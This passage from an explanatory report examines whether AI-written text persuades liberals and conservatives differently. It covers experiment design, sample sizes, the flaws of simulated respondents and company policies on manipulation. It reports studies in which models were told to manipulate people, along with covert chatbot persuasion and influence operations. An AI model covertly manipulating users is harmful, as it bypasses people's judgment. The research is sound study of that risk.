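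Chatbots that text voters have had trouble getting replies. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters responded. Even if every reply led to a conversation that moved the voter 10 points, the average effect across all targeted voters would be 0.17 points. One supporter of the method, Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, told CBS News that it could help people feel listened to (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026).

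Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. He concludes that experiments make persuasion look easy because the participants have already agreed to pay attention.

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, also sees attention as the main obstacle. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), he cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A saving of a quarter to a half would interest any campaign, but it is much smaller than a chatbot's ability to talk to thousands of people a day might suggest.

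The argument about attention is strong, but the election results are weak evidence. Polls can miss by four points for many reasons, and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. The final polls would already have reflected any earlier persuasion by the advertisements. An AI-generated video also differs from a conversation with a chatbot, so its failure wouldn't tell us much about chatbots.

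Effects of a realistic size would also be too small to detect in election results. If chatbots moved the 8% of adults who use them for election information by 1 percentage point, as the covert chatbot did on the policy question, the total shift would be 0.08 points, or 8 votes in every 10,000. If instead the 3% who wanted help choosing a candidate moved by 21 points, as people did after the open conversation, the shift would be about 0.7 points. That could decide a close race, but it is much smaller than the polling error. A campaign that used chatbots only on undecided voters in a few districts would be even harder to detect.

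The UK AI Security Institute, in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), lists reports of extremist groups using AI to recruit and of influence operations using it to write in many languages. It adds that these cases don't establish how effective the influence is. Like the midterm spending, they show that people are trying to influence others.

Differences between the parties would be even harder to detect in election results than the effects themselves. If chatbots moved that 8% by an average of 1 point, and moved the Democrats among them twice as far as the Republicans, the average shift across all voters in each party would differ by about 0.05 points. Surveys and audits can show who uses chatbots and what they read, and field experiments can put a rough limit on how much it changes their views. Testing whether the same text moves one party further than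 the other still requires a controlled experiment with a very large sample.

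## How to test for a difference between political groups

To test whether AI text persuades liberals and conservatives differently, an experiment has to measure all four effects in the table from the first section. It also needs enough topics, texts and people to keep one weak essay or an unlucky sample from producing the result. This design isn't complicated, but none of the AI experiments described so far meets all these conditions in its published results.

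### The experiment, step by step

Before participants read a text, researchers ask them about their ideology, party, opinion on the topic and anything else they plan to compare, such as trust in AI.

The researchers then randomly assign texts within each group. Among both liberals and conservatives, a quarter read a left-slanted text, a quarter read a right-slanted text and half read a control text. Many people will therefore read arguments they already agree with, which lets the researchers separate the direction gap from the reader gap.

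The texts should cover many topics, with several texts for each side. Twenty topics with five texts per side would take 200 slanted texts, which a language model can write in an afternoon. Some topics should be left-wing causes and others right-wing causes, unlike in Shu and colleagues' experiment, where both protests were left-wing. Taking the topics from an existing list, such as the questions in a national survey, makes it harder to choose ones that suit a hypothesis. Using many topics chosen this way wouldn't fully answer Baron and Jost's objection about the choice of topics, but it would come much closer than using two policies.

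Before the experiment, equal numbers of liberals and conservatives rate how strong each argument is, without knowing what instructions produced it. The researchers can then rewrite any pair in which one side's text is clearly stronger. People should do this rating rather than models, which are poor substitutes. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the materials from four earlier experiments, two of which had asked people to rate arguments. The models' ratings correlated moderately with people's in one of those two experiments and weakly in the other.

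The two sides' texts should also be similar in style. Chen and colleagues had a model score 4,790 of their conversations from 1 to 5 on ten persuasion strategies. Each extra point for urging people to act, for example by calling a representative, was associated with 0.38 points more movement on the five-point opinion scale. Each extra point for challenging the user was associated with 0.33 points less. These correlations may not be causal, since a bot may challenge people more when they resist persuasion. But if a model urges action more often when it writes for one side, that could make that side's texts more persuasive.

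The control text should describe the same subject without taking a side, and raters from both parties should check that it is neutral. A small extra group could read something unrelated to show whether the control text itself changes opinions, as Fisher and colleagues' neutral bot did on liberal topics.

Afterwards, everyone answers the same opinion question as before, on the same scale. Some researchers used to avoid asking twice because they feared people would stick to their first answer. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared the designs and found that asking twice made estimates much more precise and introduced little or no bias. Jordan, Trexler and Ollerenshaw, in *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, point out that a broad change in practice rested on that one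 study. The bias would matter most here if it differed by party, for example if conservatives felt more bound by their first answer. Researchers can check for this by leaving out the first opinion question for a random part of the sample.

The last precaution is to preregister the analysis by filing a dated plan before collecting any data. The plan should specify an interaction test for each gap and say how the researchers will define the groups and combine the topics. Chen and colleagues had planned to combine their results with a method that assumes one true effect per model, but switched to a method that lets the effect vary between issues and sides. The switch was sensible given how much the effect varied, and they report that their findings didn't depend on it. In a test of a small gap, though, a switch like that could determine whether the result is significant.

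A chatbot experiment can follow the same steps if researchers assign the bot's side at random, regardless of the participant's views. The bot will still write different things to different people. To see how much that matters, researchers could show the finished conversations to new readers from both parties. If a gap between the parties appeared in the live conversations but not among people who read the same transcripts, the most likely cause would be how the bot adapted to each participant.

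### How many people it takes

Suppose *N* people take part in the simplest case, where half read a slanted text and half read the control. Half of each group are liberals and half are conservatives, and answers have a standard deviation of σ throughout. An average of *n* answers has a variance of σ²/*n*, and when we subtract one average from another their variances add up. This gives two standard errors:

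- The overall effect compares two averages of *N*/2 people each, so its standard error is √(2 × σ²/(*N*/2)) = 2σ/√*N*.
- The difference between the effects on liberals and on conservatives involves four averages of *N*/4 people each, so its standard error is √(4 × σ²/(*N*/4)) = 4σ/√*N*.

If a sample is split evenly between two parties, the standard error of the difference between the parties' effects is twice that of the overall effect. Each party's effect is estimated from half as many people, which multiplies its standard error by √2. The difference contains the errors of both effects, which multiplies the standard error by √2 again.

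Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. At the 5% level, this requires a true effect of 2.8 standard errors. The threshold for significance is at 1.96, and the other 0.84 puts 80% of the possible estimates above it. Setting 2.8 standard errors equal to the effect and solving for *N* gives these sample sizes:

| What the experiment should detect | People needed |
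|---|---|
| An overall effect of 0.2 standard deviations | 784 |
| A gap of 0.2 between the groups | about 3,140 |
| A gap of 0.1 between the groups | about 12,540 |
| A gap of 0.1, adjusting for earlier opinion | about 4,500 |

The last row assumes a correlation of 0.8 between people's opinions before and after. Earlier opinion predicts 64% of the variation in later opinion (0.8²), and the adjustment removes that part, so the experiment needs only 36% as many people. The reduction would be smaller on obscure topics, because people who have never thought about a subject may not give a stable answer. With a correlation of 0.5, the experiment would need about 9,400 people.

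*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, explains why detecting a gap of 0.1 between political groups takes 16 times as many people as detecting an overall effect of 0.2. By its calculations, researchers who recruited only the 784 people needed for the overall effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting the gap. If they did get a significant result, their estimate would on average be more than three times the true gap. Small experiments that report a difference between the groups are therefore likely to exaggerate it, even when the difference is real.

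The factor of 16 applies when the gap is half the size of the overall effect. If a text moved one party 0.4 standard deviations and the other not at all, 784 people would be enough to detect the difference. A difference this large is easy to find, but the realistic case, where both parties move and one moves somewhat further, is harder to detect.

These sample sizes also apply to the full design with two slants. Let *L*, *R* and *C* be the average opinions after the left-slanted, right-slanted and control texts, with higher numbers more liberal. Averaged over the two parties, the direction gap is *L* + *R* − 2*C*. Half the participants should read the control text because its average counts twice. With that split, the direction gap and the opposition gap both have a standard error of 4σ/√*N*, the same as before.

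The reader gap is half the difference between *L* − *R* among conservatives and *L* − *R* among liberals. The control text cancels out, and the standard error is only about 2.8σ/√*N*. With 12,540 people, researchers would have 80% power to detect a reader gap of 0.07. Researchers who cared only about the reader gap could omit the control group and detect a gap of 0.1 with about 3,140 people, or about 1,130 after adjusting for earlier opinion.

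### Common errors and how to spot them

When an article reports a separate p-value for each party but doesn't test the difference between them, its claim that the parties differ may rest on comparing significance levels. The statistics blog Data Colada lists this among the likely reasons so many published studies of interactions seem to have worked despite small samples. According to the blog, a more likely reason is that researchers whose first test fails try other ways of dividing the sample, such as by the age of people's fathers, until one gives a significant result.

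Testing many groups produces false differences, even without any bad intent. If no real differences exist, a researcher who tests 14 unrelated characteristics at the usual 5% threshold has about a 51% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. A difference between oddly specific groups, such as older moderate Democrats, is a warning sign if the researchers don't report how many other groups they examined. Making the threshold stricter to account for the number of tests solves the problem, but the study then needs more participants.

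If there is a ceiling, the answers people give before reading the text cluster at one end of the scale. Researchers can repeat the analysis without people who started near the end the text argued for. If the gap between liberals and conservatives then disappears, a ceiling probably caused it.

A yes/no outcome can make equal effects look unequal when the groups start at different distances from the cutoff between yes and no. Suppose half of liberals and 7% of conservatives support a policy, and a text moves everyone 0.2 standard deviations toward supporting it. If opinions in each group follow a bell curve, support rises by about 8 percentage points among liberals and 3 among conservatives. Liberals appear to respond more than twice as strongly, although both groups moved equally far. A gap that shrinks or reverses when opinion is measured on the full scale is a sign of this problem, as happened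 for the minimum wage in Chen and colleagues' November experiment.

Using too few texts is harder to notice, because published standard errors often leave out the variation between texts. Suppose the persuasiveness of texts on the same side has a standard deviation of 0.1. With one text per side, this variation alone gives the direction gap a standard error of 0.14, and recruiting more people wouldn't reduce it. With 25 texts per side it falls to about 0.03, and with 100 to about 0.014. Even with 25 texts per side, the power to detect a direction gap of 0.1 with 12,540 people drops from 80% to about 59%. Readers of a study can look for results by text or by topic. If leaving out a single topic changes the conclusion, the result depends more on that topic than on politics.

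The conservatives in an online panel may also differ from conservatives elsewhere. They might be younger or more educated, or follow politics less closely. Researchers can detect some of these differences by comparing the panel's conservatives with those in a good national survey on background and initial opinions. They can also check whether the gap in persuasion changes a lot when they weight the sample to match the population. Weighting can't correct for traits nobody measured, such as willingness to change one's mind. If the panel simply has too few conservatives, researchers can use a larger sample. When conservatives make up only 20% of the sample, detecting a gap of 0.1 in the one-text design takes about 19,600 people instead of 12,540.

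### Small gaps and no gap

In an experiment with 20 topics, some topics will show large gaps between liberals and conservatives by chance. Shrinkage estimates correct for this by pulling each topic's result toward the average across topics, and they pull the noisiest results most.

For example, suppose 4,500 people each read about one of the 20 topics. After adjustment for earlier opinion, the reader gap on a single topic would have a standard error of about 0.11. Suppose also that the average gap across topics is 0.02, and that the true gaps vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.05. One topic, perhaps gun control, has a measured gap of 0.25, which looks clearly significant. The shrinkage estimate keeps 0.05²/(0.05² + 0.11²), or about 17%, of the distance between that gap and the average, which gives a gap of 0.06.

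The shrunken estimate is a better guess than 0.25 if gun control is like the other topics in the set. If it is unusual, shrinkage will hide part of a real difference, so researchers should also publish the raw results. They also need a fair number of topics to estimate how much the true gaps vary. With only two, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, that estimate would be close to guesswork.

Researchers may also want to show that the parties respond alike. A non-significant interaction test can't show this, but an equivalence test can. Researchers choose in advance the smallest gap that would matter, say 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. They then test whether the gap is above −0.1 and whether it is below 0.1. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, which happens when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.1 and 0.1, they can say any difference is too small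 to matter.

With 12,540 people, an estimated gap of 0.02 in the one-text design would have a 90% interval from about −0.04 to 0.08, and would pass. With 3,140 people, the interval would extend about 0.12 on either side of the estimate, so even an estimate of zero would fail. The party difference that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested (p = 0.40) would also fail, because its interval would extend about 0.18 on either side, based on the rough standard error worked out earlier.

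Choosing the limit is the hard part. A gap of 0.1 standard deviations is modest if a chatbot conversation moves people 0.36, as the open conversation did in Velez and colleagues' experiment. But a short article or advertisement typically moves people only about 0.1 overall, so a gap that size could mean one party moved three times as far as the other (0.15 against 0.05). A limit of 0.05 makes more sense for short texts, but it requires four times as many people, or about 18,000 even after adjusting for earlier opinion.

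### Simulated respondents

Recruiting thousands of participants is expensive, so some researchers use language models to simulate them. They tell a model that it is, say, a 45-year-old man and a strong Republican, then give it a message and the survey questions.

Models can be good at predicting which messages work. Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, describes a study in *Nature*, led by the Harvard psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, in which GPT-4 predicted the results of many social science experiments. Its predictions for 70 American survey experiments correlated strongly with the real effects but were systematically too large.

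Language models can simulate people's answers realistically and still misjudge how much a message changes them. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three small models to simulate a climate experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. The models predicted individual answers about as well as simple statistical formulas did, but their errors in estimating how far each message moved people were about twice as large as the formulas' errors (roughly 9 percentage points against 4). Across countries, the accuracy of the simulated answers was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the estimated effects. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers usually made the estimated effects less accurate.

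Simulated respondents are particularly poor at reproducing differences between the parties. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, had three models answer American surveys as simulated respondents. The simulated Democrats and Republicans were 1.4 to 2.2 times as far apart as real ones, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers. Using a better model didn't help, as GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme of the three, and its simulated members of the same party varied less than half as much as real ones.

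Bang and colleagues explain this with an old finding that most people form their views issue by issue, and only the politically engaged have consistent views across issues. When given a party label, the models seem to treat everyone as politically engaged. One likely but unproven reason is that people with strong, consistent views write much of the political text that models learn from.

Too little variety among a party's simulated members would distort a test of the reader gap, even if their opinions were right on average. GPT-6.1 Sol's simulated party members varied only 41% as much as real ones, which would make a gap of 0.1 standard deviations look like 0.24. Researchers can also simulate as many people as they like, and in a large enough sample, any quirk in how a model simulates conservatives will be statistically significant.

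Making the answers more random reduces the false uniformity but makes simulated people switch sides too often. When real people answered the same questions ten days apart, 8% of their answers switched sides. With the usual remedies, the rate for simulated people in one model was 15–18%, so a before-and-after experiment would record changes of opinion that no message had caused. Bang and colleagues did better by giving each simulated person a level of political interest, a set of values and some lasting disagreements with their own party. But news stories that moved real people by 0.10 standard deviations moved the improved simulated people by 0.3 to 0.5.

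The wording of the role also matters a great deal, because a researcher could get a large or a small party difference by changing a few lines of the prompt. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), simulated partisans disliked the other party far more than real Americans do. Removing only the part of the description about hostility to the other side brought their dislike into line with a national survey, and removing more took it below the survey's level. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) reports that one established method overstated partisan bias by more than 50%, while personas with very long life stories came closer to human answers.

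*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* also cites evidence that models caricature right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones, so a study that uses models as readers could find a difference that real readers don't show. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) asked six small models how likely they were to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine, on a scale from 1 to 5. For tweets that used techniques such as name-calling or appeals to fear, the average was 3.43 when the models played right-leaning users and 2.41 when they played left-leaning ones. For other tweets, the averages were almost the same (3.43 and 3.36). The result may show only how the models have learned to portray conservatives. It isn't enough to conclude that conservatives fall for manipulative language, because the experiment had no human participants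 and endorsing a tweet isn't the same as changing one's mind.

Simulations can also miss a difference that exists, or get the direction of an effect wrong. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used data from America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 registered voters read balanced briefings and discussed them. Afterwards the voters were 0.21 points less hostile to the other party on a scale from 0 to 10. Voters simulated by GPT-5.1 read the same briefings and became 0.50 points more hostile. Those simulated by three other models became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the real voters, and those simulated by DeepSeek V3 hardly changed.

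Among the real voters, hostility fell by 0.37 points for Republicans and 0.07 for Democrats. The Republicans and Democrats simulated by GPT-5.1 both became more hostile, by 0.41 and 0.37 points, so the simulation showed almost no difference between the parties. The comparison is imperfect because the real voters also talked to each other, although Wali and Tayyab got similar results when they added simulated discussion. A stronger reason to doubt the simulation is that GPT-5.1's voters became 0.75 points less hostile when Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess. That is over three times the change that a real political event had produced in real people.

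In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues made simulations more accurate by training models on 2.9 million answers from 210 past experiments. Accuracy improved even for studies the models hadn't seen. But "digital twins", models built to imitate particular people, don't yet reproduce those people's views, according to Gupta (2026) in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*. For now, researchers can use simulated readers to find confusing questions or test their analysis code, but a party gap among simulated readers is not evidence of one among people.

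Language models can also supplement human participants instead of replacing them. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) works out when adding a model's predictions to data from a human experiment makes the estimates more precise. Like opinions measured before the experiment, the predictions account for some of the variation in people's answers. The real answers still determine the size of the effect, so a model that caricatures conservatives would mostly just improve precision less. In a persuasion experiment that has already measured people's prior opinions, a model's predictions would probably add little.

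## What unequal effects mean for judging risk

A well-designed test might find that a model's text shifts conservatives' views more than liberals'. The harm the model could do would also depend on who used it and whether the text was true, so the test result alone would not be enough to judge that harm. Current rules and company policies offer little guidance, because none of the main ones calls for results by political group.

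### What rules and companies ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out its safety and security chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on AI policy, adds that they must describe how each risk could arise and should also look for harms to democratic processes. But the code includes no instruction to compare political groups.

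The AI Act bans some manipulative techniques, but only when they cause significant harm or are likely to (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). It would be hard to argue that a model breaks this rule just because it shifts one party's supporters a few points further than the other's.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the newest on Google DeepMind's list, sets a threshold for manipulation that Google calls exploratory. A model meets it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and the change is likely to add to harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The wording doesn't specify whose beliefs must change, so it could cover a model that changes everyone's beliefs moderately or one that changes a small group's beliefs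 a lot.

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. In the experiments on public policy, some people talked with the model and others read cards that argued for one side. American topics included work requirements for Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. Among people who initially opposed the side presented to them, the odds of switching were 2.1 times as high with a model told to manipulate them as with the cards, and 1.8 times as high with a model that had the same goal but no instruction to manipulate.

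The study reports results by country, subject and starting opinion, but not by party, and its published list of survey questions includes none on party or ideology. The researchers could easily have added one, and because they assigned the side of the argument at random, they could have measured all four effects in the first section's table. But only 1,362 Americans took part in the policy experiment. If two-thirds of them talked with the model and the parties were equally represented, the difference between the model's effects on the two parties would have a standard error of about 0.12 standard deviations. The experiment would have had at least 80% power only for differences of about 0.32 standard deviations or more.

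Comparing parties would also require a different test from the one the researchers used to compare countries. The researchers found differences between countries on every outcome and concluded that results from one country may not apply in another. But they compared how often people in each country changed their minds or took action, not how much the model added to the effect of the cards. If people in India were more willing to sign a petition whatever they had read, the test would show a difference even if the model had the same effect everywhere.

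xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation, but OpenAI has moved back and forth on the subject. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. Its recent models had already reached "medium" risk on persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now see persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

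In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with laws in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). The framework brings back harmful manipulation, including election interference, as one of four serious risks. It defines three levels of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and says that monitoring after release may be better than testing beforehand.

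Monitoring could catch a propaganda campaign, but it can't show whether ordinary answers move one party further than the other, because OpenAI can see what people type but not what they would have believed without the chatbot. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework again because of a model's hacking ability, not persuasion.

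The United States government has taken more interest in political slant. In December 2025, Reuters reported that the government would require companies to measure political bias in the AI they sell to federal agencies (cited in DiGiuseppe and Robison). This requirement is more relevant to liberals and conservatives than the manipulation rules are, but measuring bias in a model's answers doesn't show whether those answers change anyone's mind.

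### What an average hides

Two texts can have the same average effect but opposite consequences for political division. The table shows three simple cases, assuming equal numbers of liberals and conservatives. The first two use a five-point opinion scale and the third a 100-point scale.

| Effect of the text | Average opinion | Distance between the sides |
|---|---|---|
| Moves everyone left by 0.19 | Moves left by 0.19 | Unchanged |
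| Moves only conservatives, to the right by 0.17 | Moves right by 0.085 | Grows by 0.17 |
| Moves liberals left by 3 and conservatives right by 3 | Unchanged | Grows by 6 |

The first two cases resemble the liberal and conservative history summaries in Shu and colleagues' experiment, if we treat the effects that weren't statistically significant as zero. In the third case, someone who measured only the average effect would conclude that the model had no effect.

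The three gaps from the first section affect these outcomes differently. Suppose everyone reads one left-slanted and one right-slanted text of equal length, and the effects add up. Liberals then move left by *a* − *c* and conservatives by *b* − *d*. This gives:

- movement of the average to the left = (*a* + *b* − *c* − *d*) / 2, which is the direction gap
- reduction in the distance between the sides = *b* + *c* − *a* − *d*, which is twice the opposition gap

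With the numbers in the first section's invented table, the average moves 1 point left and the sides come 6 points closer together.

The reader gap doesn't appear in either result. If conservatives are easier to persuade in general, the left-slanted text moves them extra distance to the left, and the right-slanted text moves them the same extra distance to the right. So if people read equal amounts of each slant, the long-debated question of whether one side is more open to persuasion matters little for the overall outcome. It matters more when one slant dominates. If everyone read only the left-slanted text, the distance between the sides would shrink by *b* − *a*, which is the reader gap plus the opposition gap.

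### Counting who is exposed

To estimate the effect on a whole population, one can multiply each group's share of the population by the proportion exposed and by the effect on those people, then add the results:

total shift = sum of (group share × exposure × effect)

Suppose a population has two groups of equal size. In the first, 40% of people use a chatbot that moves its users 1 point. In the second, 20% use it and it moves them 3 points in the same direction. The average shift across the population is (0.5 × 0.4 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.2 × 3) = 0.5 points.

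Multiplying the average exposure by the average effect would give 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which is too high because the group that is easier to persuade uses the chatbot less. If the first group moved left and the second moved right, the net shift would be only 0.1 points to the right, but the groups would move one point further apart.

Errors in estimating exposure can matter as much as errors in measuring persuasion. If exposure in the second group were 30% instead of 20%, the total would rise by 0.15 points, the same increase as if the effect on that group were 4.5 points instead of 3. There are few figures on chatbot use by party, so a survey of who uses chatbots for politics might improve estimates of the risk more cheaply than another persuasion experiment.

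Estimating the risk also requires effects measured in ordinary use. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, covert argument in everyday chatbot use had about a tenth of the effect of an open conversation. If the effects of 1 and 3 points came from open conversations, and everyday use reduced them by the same proportion, the total would be about 0.05 points.

### Limits on the average or on the most affected group

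Suppose a regulator wants to stop models from moving opinion by more than 5 points. One model moves liberals and conservatives 4 points each. Another moves liberals 7 points and conservatives not at all. A limit on the average effect would allow both models. A limit on the effect in the most affected group would block only the second, even though the first moves opinion more on average (4 points against 3.5).

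If the concern is an election result, the average effect is the better measure, provided it accounts for who sees the text. A large effect on a small group may change few votes. But if the concern is manipulation, a lack of effect on some people doesn't make up for the effect on others. Akbulut and colleagues consider manipulation harmful even when it fails, because it tries to get around a person's judgment. On that view, results by group are useful because they can show who is most at risk of harm.

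Limiting the effect on the most affected group is difficult in practice because the largest of several estimates is usually too high. Suppose a model really moves each of ten separate groups 3 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point. The largest estimate will average about 4.5 points, and there is a 21% chance that at least one will exceed 5. A company could reduce that chance by testing fewer groups, although the regulator wants it to test more.

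The regulator could avoid this by naming a few groups in advance and requiring the upper end of each group's 95% confidence interval to fall below the limit. A model that moves a group 3 points would then pass for that group only about half the time if the standard error was 1 point, but 98% of the time if it was 0.5. This would give the company a good reason to recruit the four times as many participants needed to halve the standard error.

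It would probably make sense to set separate limits on the average shift and on the change in distance between liberals and conservatives. If a model pushes each side 3 points outward, the gap between them grows by 6 points, but a single limit on the shift in the most affected group would catch that model only if the limit were below 3 points.

### When an unequal effect is fair

An accurate correction should have more effect on the side where more people believe the false claim. Suppose 60% of conservatives and 20% of liberals believe a false claim, and a chatbot persuades a third of the believers in each group to give it up. Belief falls by 20 percentage points among conservatives and by about 7 among liberals. The effect is three times as large on conservatives, although believers in both groups responded equally.

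Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing only people who hold the false belief, as DiGiuseppe and Robison did. Of their initial 2,414 respondents, 93% held at least one of the six economic misconceptions, and the chatbot changed minds in both parties.

Requiring AI-written political text to affect both parties equally would be a mistake, because a company could comply by making its corrections less convincing to the party with more false beliefs on the subject. That would leave more people misinformed without making the model any fairer.

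However, a model can say only true things and still be biased, for example by correcting conservatives' mistakes and ignoring liberals'. A fair test needs false beliefs from both sides, but people may disagree about which side a belief belongs to. DiGiuseppe and Robison treat it as a Democratic position that trade deficits make a country poorer and that buying American makes it richer. That is debatable, since Donald Trump has campaigned against trade deficits for years. Many political disputes, such as how high the minimum wage should be, depend on values as well as facts, so there is no single correct view that a model should move people toward.

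Another way to judge an unequal effect is by how the model persuaded people. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) distinguishes between using facts to help people make choices in their own interest and exploiting their emotions or weaknesses in reasoning to trick them. If conservatives moved further because the model gave them better evidence, that would be less worrying than if they moved further because it frightened them.

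The size of an effect doesn't show which of these happened. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy experiments, Gemini used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its responses when told to and in 8.8% when only given a goal, but its effects on people's opinions didn't differ significantly between the two conditions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while blaming or disparaging another group was associated with more. Like Chen and colleagues' results on persuasion strategies, these are only correlations.

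Tests could therefore record the tactics a model uses for each side as well as their effects. If a model appealed to fear only when arguing for one party's policies, that would be evidence of bias even if its text persuaded members of both parties equally.

### Whether to publish results by group

Results by political group could help campaigns decide whom to target. If a chatbot moved 5% of one group to its side and 3% of another, a campaign that contacted 10,000 people in the first group would change about 500 minds. If it split those contacts equally between the groups, it would change about 400. The extra 100 would be a worthwhile gain if both groups were equally easy to reach.

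But a campaign can run its own trial, and would probably need to, because the average result over many topics is a poor guide to the effect of one candidate's message. If companies kept their results secret, campaigns with money for testing could still find out whom to target, while voters and independent researchers would know less. Google DeepMind has released the materials for its manipulation experiments so that others can repeat them, according to King.

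A more likely danger is that politicians would use the results to attack chatbots. A headline that ChatGPT is especially good at changing conservatives' minds could make even its accurate corrections less persuasive, as the warnings in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment did. Publishing the results' uncertainty and the number of groups tested would make such a headline harder to justify, but wouldn't prevent it.

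A reasonable compromise is to publish the main results by group and give approved researchers the individual texts and the results by topic. Outsiders would then have to trust those researchers to check whether a single topic produced the difference. That is a drawback, but a smaller one than leaving the company as the only judge of its own results.

### Privacy and political opinions

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives special protection to data about political opinions. Organizations may use such data only in certain circumstances, such as with a person's explicit consent or for scientific research with safeguards. Britain kept this rule after leaving the EU.

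These rules don't prevent experiments with volunteers. Akbulut and colleagues already collected political opinions when they asked 1,217 British volunteers about policies such as police use of facial recognition. Asking them which party they support would add to the sensitive data the researchers hold without introducing a new kind.

Monitoring ordinary users is much harder to reconcile with privacy. To find out whether its chatbot affects liberals and conservatives differently, a company would have to ask users about their politics or infer them from private conversations. Users might reasonably object to such inferences, even if they were meant to check for bias, because the company could also use them to target users. OpenAI's preference for monitoring over tests before release therefore makes it harder to get results by political group.

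An outside research team can recruit volunteers without telling the company their politics, as the Princeton researchers did in their audit of ChatGPT. It can also publish only totals for large groups, so that nobody can identify the few Republicans in a small town who took part.

Relying on volunteers could still distort the comparison. People who distrust AI may be less willing to join a study of it, and Republicans are more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT is biased against them. If the most suspicious Republicans stayed away, the study would make Republicans look easier to persuade than they are.
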